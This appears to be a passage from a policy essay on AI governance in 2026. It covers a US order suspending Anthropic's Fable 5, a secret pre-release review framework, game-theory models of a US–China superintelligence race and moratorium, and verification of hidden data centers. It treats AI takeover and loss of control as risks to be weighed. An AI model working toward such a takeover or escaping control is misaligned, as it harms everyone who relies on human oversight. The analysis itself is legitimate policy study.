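This is strong evidence that an American company does not hold power against its own government today. Within hours of receiving a letter from a cabinet secretary, Anthropic had withdrawn its best products from hundreds of millions of people. It disagreed with the decision but obeyed it, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company needs banks, courts, electricity and customers, and a government can interfere with all of them.

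The evidence is weaker for a company close to superintelligence. The order restricted foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using the models for research. A company would not be selling its best model during a secret intelligence explosion, and stopping its sales would not stop the explosion. The government would also have to know about the model. It knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it and had tested it with officials beforehand. If a company gained a decisive advantage before the government noticed, a letter from the Commerce Department might no longer have much effect.

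### A framework the public may not read

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing new models by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies have read the rules, while most developers of open-source models have not. So the secrecy gives the biggest companies an advantage over smaller competitors, which may one day have to follow rules they have never seen.

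The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. It then sued. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is seven pages long. The government's reasons for withholding it included the exemptions for classified information and for privileged internal documents.

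Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of the tests could help a hostile government or a careless company get around them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing which law gives the president this authority.

The government may also have told the public less about frontier AI models in 2026, even as officials learned more about them. In June the administration reportedly told the federal body that tests advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

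Critics on both the left and the right call the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that a president could use the same power to give his own party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other party, or to hold up a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. On the right, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system from the start.

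There is no public evidence that any of these possible abuses has happened. Some observers suspect that the June order was revenge for the quarrel over military uses of Claude. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it suggests a wider concern about new models, but the government treated the two companies differently. Outsiders will have trouble telling a security decision from a political one as long as the rules are secret.

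### Whether state control spreads power or moves it

The events of 2026 spread power in one respect. Before June, a company could release a frontier model whenever it liked. Now, in practice, the company and the executive branch must both agree to a release, so each can stop the other from releasing something dangerous.

But this covers only the release of models to the public. The only comparable check on the government misusing AI it has bought is the conditions in the supplier's contract, and the Anthropic dispute suggests that those are fragile. If a company and the White House decide together to keep a model for themselves, no one outside has to agree. An essay for Just Security argues that the June order increases the power of industry and the White House together. Kokotajlo expects the same partnership in a secret AGI project, and the committee of executives and officials in *AI 2027*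 is an extreme version of it.

State control has mostly moved power from companies to the executive branch. This makes a takeover by a company's leaders less likely, because a government with an army is watching them, but it makes a takeover by a president more likely, because he learns about every new model early and has influence over everyone who makes them. The president is also the more dangerous of the two, since he already has the army and the legal authority that a chief executive would have to acquire.

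Spreading the power would take a law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, but he would have to disclose the restriction, courts would review it, and Congress could perhaps overrule it. Such a law would make it harder for a president to misuse the power, because judges and legislators would know what he was doing and could try to stop him.

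That would be much better than a private letter, but it might still be too slow. Courts often take months to decide a case, and the government would probably be using a model that can help with a coup long before anyone asked permission to sell it. Legislators and judges would also need to know about internal models, and they would need their own technical staff to understand what they were told.

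Even a perfect division of power in Washington would leave China with the same reasons to steal or sabotage an American superintelligence.

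## Proposals to halt or slow the race by agreement

If the United States and China both stopped short of superintelligence, neither would have a reason to steal it, sabotage it or build it in secret. People who favor racing usually answer that an agreement to stop could not last, because each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Whether they are right depends on how much harm a race would do and how much the winner would gain.

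### When holding back is the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a game between two countries, with payoffs in arbitrary units, then change the payoffs to reflect one argument at a time.

| Version | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
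| 3. Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The second version lowers the value of a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including a takeover by the AI and a preventive war, and argue that making AI obedient would prevent only the takeover. If each had a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent. A race would also hurt safety research. If it doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.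 But if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back is worth 0, so both countries would race.

In the third version, a government that races alone gets a payoff of only 3, because the first builder might not be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is now "no longer the dominant strategy", which is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

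Their conclusion therefore needs another assumption, which could be that a country can influence its rival. Suppose China is sure to race if the United States does, and has a chance *a* of holding back if the United States holds back. In the third version, racing is then worth 1 to the United States and holding back is worth 3 × *a*, so holding back is better if *a* is more than one in three. With the payoffs in the first version, *a* would have to be more than two in three. This assumption is reasonable for governments that watch each other for years, but it works only if China can see that the United States is holding back.

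Cooperation may also be worth more than it is in the first three versions. In the fourth, the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because the countries could share safety research and would be less likely to go to war. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5 × *p* and racing is worth 1 + 2 × *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one in three.

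But the countries would get the extra 2 only from an agreement that worked, so the fourth version assumes part of what its supporters need to show. The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. It was one in nine with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for the same kind of game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything except the order of the payoffs.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

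Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would pause work on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause and make their AI as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1. The rest depends on how far apart the countries are and on four other quantities:

- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 it gets nothing.
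- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. If it happens, both countries get −*C*, whoever built it.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small advantage almost guarantees victory.
- *s* is the safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 percent risk is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

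If the countries are equally capable, each should pause when its rival pauses as long as

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2 × (1 − *s*)) − 1,

and should pause even when its rival races as long as

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × (e^*B* − 1) / (2 × (1 − *s*)) − 1.

Here *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost a country gets from racing.

For example, let *W* be 1, as assumed in step 1 of the argument, and *σ* be 0.1. If both countries pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, but 15 percent of those victories end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth about 0.69 − 0.12 × *C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* passes 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing is better only once *C* passes 8.9.

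| Equally capable countries | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country wants to pause if the other does and race if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on trust. A pause is easier when the winner would gain less or when there is more doubt about who would win.

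If *C* is 1.6, losing control of the AI is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be much worse than living under a foreign power will consider that a low threshold. But some people disagree, and Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who believed the slogan would put *C* at or below zero and race.

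The results are less encouraging when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both sides are equally careful, and *C* is 2. The leader should pause no matter what its rival does, because it has little to gain from taking risks. The rival should race, because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. So a large American lead would make it easier for the United States to hold back, but it would also make China more tempted to exploit that restraint.

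The model's assumptions also favor a moratorium more than they appear to. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, so a mutual pause amounts to a careful race that one country eventually wins in complete safety. A lasting ban would have no winner, and nobody knows whether a temporary one would last long enough to make superintelligence safe. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a president facing an election may not choose what is best for the country in the long run.

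They argue that *C*, the perceived harm from losing control, is rising, and cite open letters, government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, so it is weak evidence of how high *C* is for the Chinese government.

Other recent papers reach similar conclusions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. Their agreement provides less support than it seems to, because a game in which a race can ruin both players will naturally favor restraint.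 It is harder to determine whether the governments believe a race could ruin them both.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear committed to racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and controls on technology typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea of a Chinese race in public rhetoric or known investment. He concluded that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes the story.

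Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added in 2025 that many leading models had open weights, which would be unlikely in a real race. This is still a good point about China, because a country that planned to rule the world with its AI would be unlikely to let everyone download it. However, companies that are behind may give models away to attract users.

Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this to argue against an American moratorium. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies will go to great lengths to keep up.

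Alibaba's $53 billion plan is far from a national crash program. Anthropic alone would spend that much on computing in about 16 months at its current rate. Wu also speaks for a company, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh was mainly concerned with China as a country. But OpenAI was a company too, and it entered the race without a government telling it to.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, but that some Chinese companies would like to build it. The government's position could change quickly. Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and a frightening American breakthrough could have a similar effect on Beijing. Public evidence could also miss a secret program. Still, if China isn't racing now, an American crash program would risk prompting it to start.

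### Finding a hidden project

Inspectors would have to check that known data centers were obeying the rules and that no others existed. Checking the known ones looks manageable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in the data centers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also think independent auditors could check compliance with limits on frontier development.

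Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country might refuse inspections because they could expose its secrets. The equipment would therefore have to show whether a data center was obeying the rules and reveal as little else as possible. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could take over most programming in 2027 or 2028, "a few years" may be too late for this equipment unless governments start building it now.

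Proving that nothing is hidden is harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance, but still allowed them underground. An AI agreement could easily have a similar gap, with strict rules for large data centers and none for anything inspectors cannot find.

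Large data centers are hard to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American ones from satellite images, building permits and other local documents, and estimates their cost and power. Outsiders would have fewer documents to work with in China, but they could still use satellite images. Under an agreement, any large undeclared data center would be a violation, so inspectors, unlike a would-be saboteur, would not have to work out how advanced its AI was.

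A cheater would therefore have to keep its project small, which would make it slow. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario and set of recommendations that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is partly an attempt to use this fact. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It also deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the major powers could destroy one another's computing capacity.

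In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The covert project would have 0.5 percent as much computing power for research as everyone else. By the earlier formula for a thief with fewer chips, with *λ* at 0.5, it would progress at 7 percent of the speed the rest of the world could reach, and would need 14 years to make the progress the rest of the world could make in one.

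A secret project that needed 14 years would give inspectors time to find it. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have only a 4 percent chance of staying hidden until it finished. But if better algorithms let it finish in two years, that chance would rise to 64 percent.

Public research helps covert projects, which can use everything that anyone publishes. But it also prevents the hoarding of discoveries that Kokotajlo once thought could give one project a runaway lead. Plan A tries to keep this benefit and limit the harm by relying more on extra chips than on better algorithms, since a covert project can copy algorithms but not data centers. That seems sensible, but it requires researchers all over the world not to pursue some promising ideas for more than a decade.

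### The pacing proposals of 2026

The mildest proposal came from AI company employees. In their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also left open who would decide when to use the tools, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Tools for detecting a secret project would have to be among the first that such an effort produced.

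In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who have feared one another's ambitions for a decade, all supported his earlier call for a slowdown.

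Evaluators inside a laboratory could see models that the company had never released, so this plan would make it much harder for an American company to hide an intelligence explosion, though it would not reveal a Chinese one. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, the wait would stretch that interval to eight or nine months. A Chinese rival that did not wait would gain two or three months with each generation. It would erase a seven-month American lead in three or four generations if it could keep up its pace without American models to copy. The plan could therefore work for a year or two without China's cooperation, but would need it after that.

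David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules serve their interests. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a small competitor cannot. But the waiting period would most burden whoever had the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The power to block training is more worrying, because it would probably belong to the executive branch, which could abuse it in the same ways as its power over releases.

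Sacks's complaint applies better to the White House's own approach. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to carry out the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

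A self-regulating industry might catch one careless company, because the others would have reason to report it. But it would be much less likely to expose a secret that the leading companies and the White House all wanted to keep.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes RAND's "Freedom of Action" plan, under which the United States would spend money now so that it could still choose later among very different policies. These policies include dominating AI development, building superintelligence jointly with China, and a verifiable global moratorium. In the harshest option short of planning for collapse, the United States would halt its own most advanced work and use every means available to prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary.

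RAND's plan leaves open whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether one country can suppress another's AI program. Supporters of a race take both for granted, but leaving the questions open seems wiser than betting everything on either answer. Some options may expire, however. If the United States keeps racing while it prepares, an intelligence explosion could begin before the tools for a moratorium are ready. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country is already neglecting these preparations, and compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

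RAND wants the US government to be able to see what AI systems and computing power exist at home and abroad, so it takes the problem of secret projects more seriously than the other American proposals do. But the United States would own the tools and decide how to use them. China could not easily tell whether a system for locating its data centers was meant to verify a treaty or to choose targets. China would have less to fear if both countries helped design and run the system.

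### Who would enforce an agreement

Some writers want an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and others want an international monopoly on advanced AI research, along the lines of the Baruch Plan. Rendall and colleagues expect both ideas to meet some of the obstacles that have long blocked international control of atomic energy. A monopoly would also recreate the problem of step 5, with an international organization instead of a company or a government. An agency that could inspect but not build would be much safer, though it would depend on governments to act on what it found.

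Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country that cheats, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might deter a country that expected a modest benefit from cheating, but probably not one that expected to rule the world within a year. Other countries would then probably fall back on sabotage, as under MAIM. An agreement would at least give them inspectors' reports to act on instead of guesses, and a chance to object while the project was still small.

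Some useful cooperation needs no enforcement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. Sharing them would not stop a race, and a dictator could use a more obedient AI as easily as anyone else. But it would reduce the chance of losing control of AI no matter who won, and a government could start without a treaty.
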